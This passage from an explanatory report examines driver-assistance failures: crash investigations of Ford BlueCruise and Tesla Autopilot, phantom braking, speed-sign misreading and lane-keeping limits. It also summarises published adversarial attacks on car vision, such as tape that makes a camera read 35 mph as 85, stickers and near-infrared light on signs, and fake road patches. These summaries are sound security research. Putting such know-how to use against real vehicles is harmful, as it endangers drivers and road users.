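In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It found that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It also found that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation.

For the San Antonio crash, the board listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. For Philadelphia, it instead listed the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run at such a speed in a work zone. Ford offers a feature that ties the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. The board thought that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

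The NTSB also found that the conditions in both crashes (a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness) were likely beyond what the Fords' warning and emergency braking systems could handle. Ford had told investigators that it would not expect any current camera-and-radar emergency braking system to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions. FMVSS 127, a US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029, covers these conditions.

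*Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* (Noble, The Detroit News) quotes a Ford spokesperson as saying that the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the board's findings but not very reassuring, because a broken part could be replaced. If every part worked as Ford intended, other cars with the same design can be expected to do the same thing in the same circumstances, and only changing the design or the conditions of its use would prevent it.

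The NTSB's recommendations follow this second line of reasoning. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. BlueCruise's hands-on mode has a limit of 113 mph. Stopping from that speed at 1 g takes about 130 metres, almost as far as gentle braking takes from 65 mph, the cut-off for Ford's ACC.

### The regulator's investigation

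NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation then covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. Ford told the agency that about 2.5 million of its Ford and Lincoln vehicles had some form of partial automation.

Across those vehicles, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents. In six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. The non-crash reports included a pattern of complaints that ACC had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. Drivers often wrote that they had expected the car to slow down, and that only hard braking, by them or the car's emergency system, had prevented a collision.

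The failure rate can't be calculated from these reports because nobody knows how many stopped vehicles the cars met or how many near misses went unreported. The reports do show that the problem is not limited to two inattentive drivers. NHTSA said provisionally that the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night appeared to be factors in the collisions and in several of the near misses.

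In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (June 2025), NHTSA asked Ford for the engineering justification for any speed threshold that restricts braking, and for the alternatives Ford considered. It also asked how the system's performance changes with closing speed, lighting, the angle of the vehicle ahead, and whether that vehicle's taillights or hazard lights are on. Ford's answers would provide real figures to replace the invented percentages above. The investigation was still ongoing when Noble reported on the NTSB's findings in spring 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

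### Earlier crashes of the same kind

Other makes of car have failed in similar ways. The NTSB traces its concern to a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash under partial automation. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck's trailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Another Tesla driver died in 2019 when the car hit a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. A crossing trailer poses the same problem for radar as a bridge, because it has almost no speed along the road. From the side, it also doesn't look like the back of a car.

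A 2018 crash in Culver City, California, shows that these collisions can happen without high speed. A Tesla was following another vehicle in slow traffic when the other vehicle changed lanes, revealing a parked fire truck. With no lead vehicle in its data, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The previous section described the same problem occurring when the system loses detection of a lead vehicle, but here the lead vehicle had actually left the lane. Later that year, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla steered out of its lane towards a highway barrier and sped up before hitting it, killing the driver.

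Detection can also come too late to help. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a Chinese expressway, and three students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) under driver assistance when it detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning. At 116 km/h, a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, more than it needs to stop when braking at 1 g. That would be ample warning for AEB, but it would leave very little time for a driver who first has to work out what is wrong.

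### Braking for nothing

Tesla drivers have also reported the opposite error, which they called "phantom braking". In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked for no apparent reason. The braking happened under ACC, with or without automated steering, and was separate from AEB.

NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. According to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency had received 1,182 complaints by then. Combining these with Tesla's records and removing duplicates gave 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars. The agency identified no crashes.

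At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. Many complaints described sunny days with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind did not react in that time, the gap would shrink by about 7 metres, which is alarming but survivable at a normal following distance. NHTSA also judged that the slowdowns had not closed the gap enough to cause a collision.

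Some of Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The timing does not prove that removing radar caused the braking, but false alarms can clearly occur without a radar echo from a bridge. Complaint numbers are only a rough guide to how often the braking happened, because they rose with news coverage and when the investigation opened.

The closure bears on Ford's argument that ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed spares surrounding traffic from sudden braking. Almost 26,000 recorded incidents of sudden braking in Teslas led to no known crash, while two failures to brake in Fords preceded three deaths. This suggests that F in the formula above is small compared with M, and that a car should brake on weaker evidence than Ford's ACC requires. But Tesla drivers usually cut the braking short, and a car that stopped completely under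 a bridge would put the traffic behind it in far more danger. Frequent false braking might also lead drivers to switch the feature off. NHTSA also noted that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at needless braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. A better network would produce such a fall, but so would a higher threshold for braking, which would also make the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. The complaints cannot establish which happened, so the same cars would have to be tested against stopped vehicles before and after the updates.

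## How speed-limit signs are read and misread

Some versions of ACC take their set speed from road signs, so they can also speed up or brake for no good reason while tracking every vehicle correctly. Euro NCAP rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, and its test protocol *Vehicle Assistance* (2026) defines intelligent ACC as ACC that takes its speed from the car's speed-limit function, with or without the driver's confirmation.

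Suppose such a car is travelling at 35 mph on an empty road when its software misreads a 35 mph sign as 85. Even with acceleration limited to 1.2 metres per second squared, as in Seyffarth's controller, the car reaches 48 mph in five seconds. A slower vehicle ahead would limit its speed. If the software instead reads the limit as too low, the car brakes in front of following traffic.

### From sign to set speed

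Of the steps that determine the car's speed, reading a sign is the plainest case of image classification. Once a detector has cut the sign out of the image, a classifier gives a score to every sign on its list. Suppose the scores are 5 for "35", 3 for "85" and 2 for "25". Software usually converts such scores into shares with a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

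share of "35" = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e²) = 0.84

The software gives "35" a share of 0.85 and the other two signs on its list 0.11 and 0.04, so it picks "35". The shares add up to 1 even when the real sign is not on the list, so a high share does not prove that the sign is on it.

The software can then compare the camera's reading with speed limits stored in a map. The map still has the limit when a truck hides the sign, but it goes out of date. Ford's Intelligent ACC uses both sources and follows the camera when they disagree. The driver can set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below the detected limit, and the system uses the adjusted limit as the new set speed.

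### The work-zone signs in Philadelphia

Before the fatal Philadelphia crash, the Ford's map listed a 55 mph limit for a stretch of road where work-zone signs showed 45 mph. The signs stood at four places, from 5,217 feet to 917 feet before the crash site. At 72 mph, the car passed the first about 49 seconds before impact and the last about 9 seconds before.

The NTSB concluded that Intelligent ACC was not engaged because the car was doing 71 to 72 mph, and with a limit of 45 and the largest tolerance, the feature would have held it to 65. This assumes that the camera read the signs correctly. If it had missed them all, the feature would have used the map's limit of 55 and allowed 75 mph, so the driver could have been using it.

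The board thought the camera should have been able to read the signs, which were clearly visible, and it is probably right. If misses were independent, a camera that missed one sign in four would miss four in a row only once in 256. But darkness or a vehicle blocking the view could affect several signs at once. Nobody can check whether the camera read the signs, because the car doesn't record the limit it detects or whether Intelligent ACC is on.

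### Misreadings on ordinary roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and compared the speed limits they displayed with the actual limits. The table shows its results, as reported in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct, by changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
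| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a car can miss a change in the limit and recover at a later sign. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over 8.7% of the distance. If missed changes caused all the errors, a wrong limit lasted on average about a third of the average distance between changes. Errors at changes matter more for ACC because a new limit makes the car change speed.

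EU approval uses only the first measure. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a system must show the right limit over 90% of a 250-mile test and may take up to two seconds after passing a sign to do so. The MG meets this requirement. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024) awarded points for each measure separately, with a threshold of 80%, so the MG would have lost the points for changes of limit.

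The size of the error also matters. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger errors. The cars also displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 100 mph. In an earlier road test, *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), a BMW showed 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. The software picks a limit from a list, and "30" and "80" look alike. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) also describes networks that often mistook a 20 sign for a 70.

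A camera can also read a sign correctly and still give the car the wrong limit. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, ran trials with a range of cars for *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018). The engineering firm Arup reports that cars staying on the motorway picked up the limits of nearby exit ramps, and that cars applied school-zone limits at all hours. A better classifier would not fix either problem, because the software has to work out which road and which hours the limit applies to.

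Engineers have known about the exit-ramp problem since at least 2010, when *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* described a system that ignores any limit with a smaller plate beneath it, such as an exit arrow, while the car stays in its lane. If the camera detects an exit-lane sign and then a lane change, the system accepts any lower limit. In one road test, the system correctly settled on 50 even though the camera and the map agreed on the same wrong number, so agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

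### Why a small change can flip the answer

These errors are all accidental. An adversarial alteration is a change someone makes to a sign, road or image to make a network give a wrong output. The change can be small because a classifier adds up many tiny pieces of evidence.

Take only two classes, and let s be the score for "35" minus the score for "85". If s is positive, the answer is "35". In the example above, s was 5 − 3 = 2. Now suppose s is a simple weighted sum:

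s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1, each w is a weight set during training, and b is a constant. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.03 in the direction that reduces the score s lowers it by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. Changing all 10,000 pixels this way lowers s by 3, from 2 to −1, and the answer becomes "85", although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range.

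Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on s is √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundred times smaller. A network can therefore handle faded and grainy images well and still fail on a pattern chosen to exploit its weights. Testing on ordinary worn signs will not reveal this weakness.

A sticker concentrates the change in a small area. If 100 pixels have weights of 0.05 and a sticker shifts each by 0.6 in the direction that lowers s, s again falls by 3.

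Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but they behave much like one for small changes to a given image. The image's starting distance from the decision boundary also matters. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign was the hardest change, probably because the two look so different, whereas speed-limit signs differ from each other only in their digits.

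The example also assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which carmakers keep secret. An attacker without them has to design the alteration on a different network and hope that it also works on the one in the car. Much of the dispute over whether these attacks threaten real cars is about how often that happens. The same question arises with altered lane markings.

### Stickers on a stop sign and a speed-limit sign

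In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from various positions. Their classifier misread the sign as they had intended in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The intended misreading was a 45 mph speed limit, according to Fortune (2020).

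*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was an early reply to Eykholt and colleagues, who had attacked a classifier. A detector has to find the sign at every size as the car approaches, so an alteration has to work under many more conditions. Researchers later made alterations that fooled detectors too, but still mostly on networks they chose themselves.

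In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported what it described as the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs. In 2020, the security company McAfee published tests of two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera system. Its researchers began with four stickers and later found that a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, on a 35 mph sign was enough to make the car display 85 mph.

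They then tested the effect on speed. When the driver double-tapped the lever to turn on cruise control, the car set the detected limit as its target speed and began accelerating towards 85. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera, and the tape did not cause a misreading, though the testing was very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then. The experiment proves that a misread sign could make a production car accelerate, but it showed this for only one old generation of camera.

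### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether laboratory attacks also work on cars now on the road. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They used three published attack methods that had already transferred between research networks, all intended to make the camera miss a sign rather than misread it.

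The researchers used two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit, and two versions of each method. The cars' features allowed them to test 30 combinations, and they ran each three times. All 18 combinations with the speed-limit sign failed every time. Of the 12 with the stop sign, two succeeded every time, both against the same car, and the other ten always failed.

The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The laboratory results also did not predict which methods would succeed. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, while a method with a published rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

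The cars drove at only 5 mph, the limit on that roof. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. The cameras therefore had far more chances to detect the sign than on a road, which probably made the attacks look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues also did not test alterations that turn one limit into another, as McAfee's tape did, so their results do not rule out such attacks on current cars.

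### Remembering a sign once seen

Wang and colleagues showed each of four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there, because their software stores a sign and its location until the car has passed it. This may partly explain the cars' resistance to attacks that hide signs, since such an attack has to work for the car's whole approach.

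Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the software could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability f. Treating the moments as independent, Wang and colleagues calculate:

chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Because the car remembers a sign once the camera has detected it, an attack that hides a real sign must work on every reading, while a false sign needs to fool the camera only once. If each attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five independent readings, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false sign 97%. Applying a version of the hiding calculation to measured results reduced one method's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6%.

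Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because a sticker that fools a network at 20 metres will often fool it at 18 metres. A missed vehicle tends to stay missed from frame to frame for the same reason. Memory also cannot explain all the results from the roof. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted every stop-sign attack, while the car fooled by two attacks did remember stop signs. Differences between the cars' networks and the research networks probably matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect the cars' software to check.

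### False signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a later experiment that supports the warning about false signs. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that networks detect as traffic signs. They then drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing. Only 21% of the people they surveyed thought the pictures showed a real sign.

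An observer in the back seat judged success from the display, so the result does not show that either car would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where a vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Still, 97% on production cars is far higher than 6.7%, and attacks that add a sign now look like the more serious threat.

Attackers may not need a visible picture. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues misled 12 research models that classify signs, from up to 20 metres away, with near-infrared light, which cameras can register but people cannot see. In a real car, the outcome would also depend on whether a later, correct reading replaces an earlier wrong one, a question Wang and colleagues left open.

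### Defences and their costs

Filtering out suspicious images without also losing genuine signs is difficult. Ma and colleagues tested several programs that look for adversarial patterns. NutNet, the most effective, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but with it running the network detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another program, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

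Better training has produced more encouraging results in a small test. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four networks on photographs of an altered 35 mph sign taken from four distances. The new training method raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. But all the photographs were taken within 5 metres of the sign, and the alterations were not designed to defeat the new method. An attacker who knew about the method could design alterations to defeat it. Having several networks vote, as the 2025 voting system does, helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

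A map is a different kind of check because a sticker on a sign cannot alter it. In its response to McAfee, Mobileye told Fortune that crowd-sourced maps would back up the camera. Under Ford's rule, the camera takes precedence over the map, so the map would not have stopped the misreading. If the map took precedence instead, the car would ignore the 45 mph signs in a work zone that its map lists at 55 mph.

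A more careful rule would accept a camera reading below the map's limit but require confirmation for a higher one. That would handle both the Philadelphia signs and McAfee's tape, but it would delay recognition of any limit raised since the last map update. It would still accept a false 5 km/h sign on a highway, so the software would also have to reject implausibly large drops. Auto Express suggests a similar filter for limits that a country does not use. In the UK, this would catch the 100 mph readings but not a 70 mph reading in a 30 mph zone.

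The remaining safeguard is to ask the driver before changing the set speed. Most drivers would refuse 85 mph on a 35 mph street if they checked the display before responding.

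## How lane keeping steers, and how it loses the lane

A misread lane line can change a car's heading and, at highway speed, put the car over the line in less than two seconds. Drivers usually have several seconds to notice when a misread speed-limit sign changes the car's speed.

Lane-keeping assist and lane centering both start by working out where the lane is, and researchers often call both of them lane-keeping assist.

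### From pixels to a steering angle

Apollo's network gives each pixel a score for how likely it is to belong to a lane line. The software keeps the pixels above a threshold, joins neighbouring ones into patches and traces the patches' edges. It projects points along these edges onto the ground and sorts them into the left line, the right line and the next line on either side. Then it describes each line by a chain of short segments or a smooth curve, such as

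x = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z²

Here z is the distance ahead and x is the distance to the left of the car's centre. The number c₀ is the line's sideways distance from the car, c₁ gives the angle between the line and the car's heading, and c₂ is half the line's curvature.

Suppose the left line is 1.95 metres to the left of the car's centre and the right line is 1.55 metres to the right. The middle of the lane is then (1.95 − 1.55)/2 = 0.2 metres to the left of the car's centre. This distance is called the cross-track error. If c₁ is 0.007 for both lines, the car points 0.4 degrees too far to the right. If c₂ is 0.0005, the lane bends left with a radius of 1,000 metres.

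A simple controller adds up a correction for each of these. With invented constants of 0.5 degrees of steering per metre of cross-track error and 0.35 per degree of heading error, the first two corrections are 0.10 and 0.14 degrees. Following the bend takes another 0.17 degrees in a car whose axles are 3 metres apart. The front wheels should turn 0.41 degrees to the left in total, which requires turning the steering wheel about 6 degrees at a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1.

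*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a last step that limits how quickly the steering can change. In the version of openpilot they studied, the limit was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. A single bad image therefore does almost no harm, and the dangerous errors, as with ACC, are the ones that last. Even if one bad image led to a command of 90 degrees, the steering could change by only 1.25 degrees before the next image, which would move the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph.

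An end-to-end network can replace this chain by taking in the image and outputting a steering angle. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks of this kind in a driving simulator. They first trained the networks to copy a conventional steering program, but a program that drives well gives few examples of recovering from a mistake. The researchers therefore let the networks drive, looked up the right steering whenever the car strayed, and added those cases to the training data. The finished networks produce no lane-line curve or cross-track error for an engineer to check.

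### When the lines disappear

Lane lines often disappear briefly, at a junction or behind a truck. Apollo fills these gaps with lines it detected earlier. A system can also follow the one line it still detects, staying half a lane's width away from it, or follow the vehicle ahead. These substitutes become less reliable the further the car travels, so at some point the system has to return steering to the driver.

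The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how Autosteer, the steering part of Tesla's Autopilot, responded in 2018 when the camera or other sensors supplied too little data. The car showed the driver a message that Autosteer was temporarily unavailable. If the driver ignored further visual and audible alerts, the car slowed down in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

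If the system hands steering back to the driver in a bend, the driver has very little time to react. If the steering straightens on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car drifts outwards by d²/2,000 metres after travelling d metres. A car 2.164 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. It drifts that far in 37 metres, or 1.2 seconds at 70 mph. Sato and colleagues put a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard at 2.5 seconds, so a useful warning has to come well before the system stops steering. Some systems give no warning, a problem that *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines in production cars.

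### How fast a steering error uses up the lane

Ghalan and colleagues calculate how much steering error a car can tolerate. They use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another, both rolling without slipping. For small steering angles, the car turns at a rate of vδ/L, where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheel in radians and L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles).

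If the steering is wrong by Δδ, the heading error after t seconds is vΔδt/L. The car's sideways speed is its forward speed times this heading error, or v²Δδt/L. Since the sideways speed grows steadily from zero, its average over T seconds is half its final value. Multiplying that average by T gives the sideways distance:

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

The Ghalan study uses the lane and car widths above, a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, a speed of 20 mph (8.94 metres per second) and an error lasting 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives

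Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The table applies the same formula to higher speeds.

| Speed | Largest error the car can absorb for 1.85 s | Time in which a 0.1-degree error uses up the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.84° | 5.4 s |
| 45 mph | 0.17° | 2.4 s |
| 70 mph | 0.07° | 1.5 s |

A steering error takes a faster car out of its lane sooner, because the car turns away from the lane more quickly and also covers more ground in the wrong direction. At 70 mph, the tolerance of 0.07 degrees, or about one degree at the steering wheel, is less than half the steering needed to follow the 1,000-metre bend.

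The formula's biggest omission is that in a real car, later images show that the car has moved off-centre, and the controller steers back. With the invented constant of 0.5 degrees per metre, a steady steering error of 0.07 degrees would push the car only 0.14 metres to the side, where the correction cancels the error. This works only if the software has located the lane correctly. If it has mistaken something else for the lane, the controller uses each new image to follow that more accurately.

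The 1.85 seconds is a rough allowance for correction. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on a simulated highway. All their driving was at 20 mph, so the figure for 70 mph is an extrapolation. The formula also assumes a constant error, whereas errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out. Assuming that the car starts perfectly centred makes the tolerance too large, while ignoring the sideways slip of tyres at high speed usually makes it too small. The researchers use this tolerance as the threshold in a mathematical proof about their networks.

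### The crash in Mountain View

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with ACC and Autosteer on. Its lane continued along the highway, while the lane to its left split off towards another road. A gore, a triangle of pavement closed to traffic, separated the two lanes. It was 630 feet (192 metres) long, with a solid white line along each side. A crash cushion, which crumples to absorb an impact, stood at the gore's wide end in front of a concrete barrier.

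The car's log gives its speed and steering once a second. The steering angles are those of the steering wheel.

| Time before impact | Distance to the cushion | Speed | Distance to vehicle ahead | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 199 m | 64.2 mph | 26 m | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 64.1 mph | 25 m | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 s | 142 m | 63.1 mph | 25 m | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 61.9 mph | None | 0.3° right |
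| 2.9 s | 86 m | 62.4 mph | None | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 65.3 mph | None | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 s | 28 m | 68.4 mph | None | 3.8° left |
| 0 s | 0 m | 70.8 mph | – | – |

The slight turn at 5.9 seconds produced a sideways acceleration of 0.122 g, or 1.2 metres per second squared. In one second, that acceleration moves a car 0.6 metres sideways and leaves it drifting at 1.2 metres per second. The steering wheel was nearly straight a second later, but by then the car was pointing into the gore.

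The vehicle ahead stayed in the highway lane. Once the Tesla was inside the gore, its ACC had no lead vehicle to follow, so the car accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that about 3.5 seconds before impact, the system regained what the NTSB called a "right high-confidence lane line". The car was then near the middle of the gore and tracking the white lines on both sides. The system could not use later frames to steer back to the lane, because they showed the car well centred between two clear lines.

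The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line separating the Tesla's lane from the gore was faded along the gore's first half, while the line on the gore's far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane, had picked out the stronger line on the left, or both. The sun was slightly left of straight ahead. Investigators who drove the route a few days later found the glare minor and the lines visible, but they could not determine how the light had affected the camera.

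Autosteer had probably made the same mistake on February 27 and March 19, during the driver's morning commute. Both times it steered left, apparently in the same place, and he steered back within two seconds. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators checked only 15 days of data, so there may have been other cases. The repetition suggests that something about the road contributed to the mistake, perhaps combined with the morning light.

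On the day of the crash, the driver did not brake or steer. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before impact. A strategy game was open on his phone, and its data use was consistent with online play, but the records do not show whether he was holding the phone.

Neither the collision warning nor AEB reacted to the crash cushion. Both relied on combined camera and radar data to recognise vehicles, and the NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed them to detect an object like this. US government tests did not require this either, since they used only vehicle-shaped targets and speeds of up to 45 mph.

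Unlike in the two Ford crashes, the NTSB included the automation in the probable cause, along with the driver's failure to respond. Autopilot had steered the Tesla out of a clear lane and into the gore, which the NTSB attributed to the system's limitations.

The road played a part too. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB thought the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. California later repainted the lines and added chevrons inside the gore. Tesla told investigators that chevrons would not have changed how the crashed car's software behaved, but might help newer versions. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB did not know whether Tesla's software changes would have prevented the crash.

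### Worn, wet, snow-covered and temporary markings

*Silence Is Not Assurance* points out that there is no generally accepted way to measure lane keeping beyond the legal minimum, so results from different studies are hard to compare. The largest road dataset is *OpenLKA* (2025), with 389.1 hours of driving in 62 production models. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to find out when these systems fail.

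On fairly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre. Failures most often involved faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp bends. On one stretch of pale road with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over. The 0.8-metre drift was more than the 0.668 metres available in the steering example.

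The researchers measured each car's position with openpilot's camera network, which they consider more reliable than most cars' own software. But faded lines also make it harder for the network to measure position, so the measurements that matter most, those taken where lines are faded, are probably the least accurate.

Some failures occurred even after the software had found the lines. Where another road merged from the right, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lane clearly but moved 0.4 metres left and then switched off its lane keeping. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a road split, a layout like the one in Mountain View. Wang and colleagues suspect Ford's software follows whichever line continues unchanged.

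In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the right because its steering could not build up fast enough. A perfect camera would not help with this. The sideways acceleration needed in a bend grows with the square of speed, and a faster car has less time to build it up. The steering force must therefore rise at a rate that grows with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed multiplies that rate by eight. Cars drifted much less on ordinary bends. By the researchers' fitted line, a bend with a radius of 167 metres adds only about 5 centimetres of outward drift.

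Lane keeping can work on one run and fail on the next, even on the same road. For *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), engineers at Vilnius Gediminas Technical University drove three cars along gently curving roads with damaged markings, wet pavement and snow on the verges. Lane keeping lost control in one or two of every four runs, and the driver had to correct the steering suddenly. Failures were rarer on dry pavement but still occurred. One car handled the problem well, alerting the driver and braking briefly before the dangerous stretch. On a straight road with good markings, all three cars reacted in time.

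The engineers also simulated a car approaching a bend at 60 km/h. It handled the bend when 19.5 metres of lane line were missing but left the road when the gap was 20.7 metres, about 1.2 seconds of driving. The exact limit applies only to that software and that bend, but the sudden failure matters because a driver whose car handles one gap smoothly has no warning that it will fail at a slightly longer one.

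Rain makes lane keeping less reliable even where the paint is good. In earlier tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, lane keeping failed 69% of the time in simulated rain, according to Automotive Fleet. Snow can hide the lines completely. *SnowyLane* (2025) presents what it describes as the first large collection of lane-detection images to include snow-covered roads. It proposes using a camera and lidar, a laser scanner, to detect standard roadside fixtures and infer from them where the hidden lines run, but most cars with lane keeping have no lidar.

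Temporary markings gave better results in Minnesota. SRF Consulting tested three passenger cars and a truck for the state's transport department in simulated work zones on a closed track, with temporary lines, lane shifts, and old lines removed or masked. SRF's own report, *Steering the Future*, says lane keeping worked well in all four vehicles and switched off only momentarily, but it gives no failure rates. A brief switch-off that is harmless on a closed track would not be harmless beside a row of concrete barriers.

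### Altered road markings

If a carmaker makes lane detection more tolerant of broken lines, the software needs less evidence before it reports a line. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes how researchers exploited this by putting stickers on the road, which led a Tesla to steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. Three small stickers were enough, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. The team had first found that the system handled imperfect markings well, and that tolerance seems to have made it easier to fool.

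Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. The Mountain View crash weakens that defence, because the driver did not react in almost six seconds. A narrower limitation is that the stickers lay where the road had no lane lines, so the experiment did not test whether Autopilot would follow a false line when real ones were present.

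Sato and colleagues tested roads that do have lines. They designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair, with a grey pattern that makes the network detect a bend where the road is straight. The real lane lines remain visible and brighter than the pattern. Once the car begins to turn, its camera views the rest of the patch from a different angle, so the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict each later image and adjusted the pattern to work on the whole sequence.

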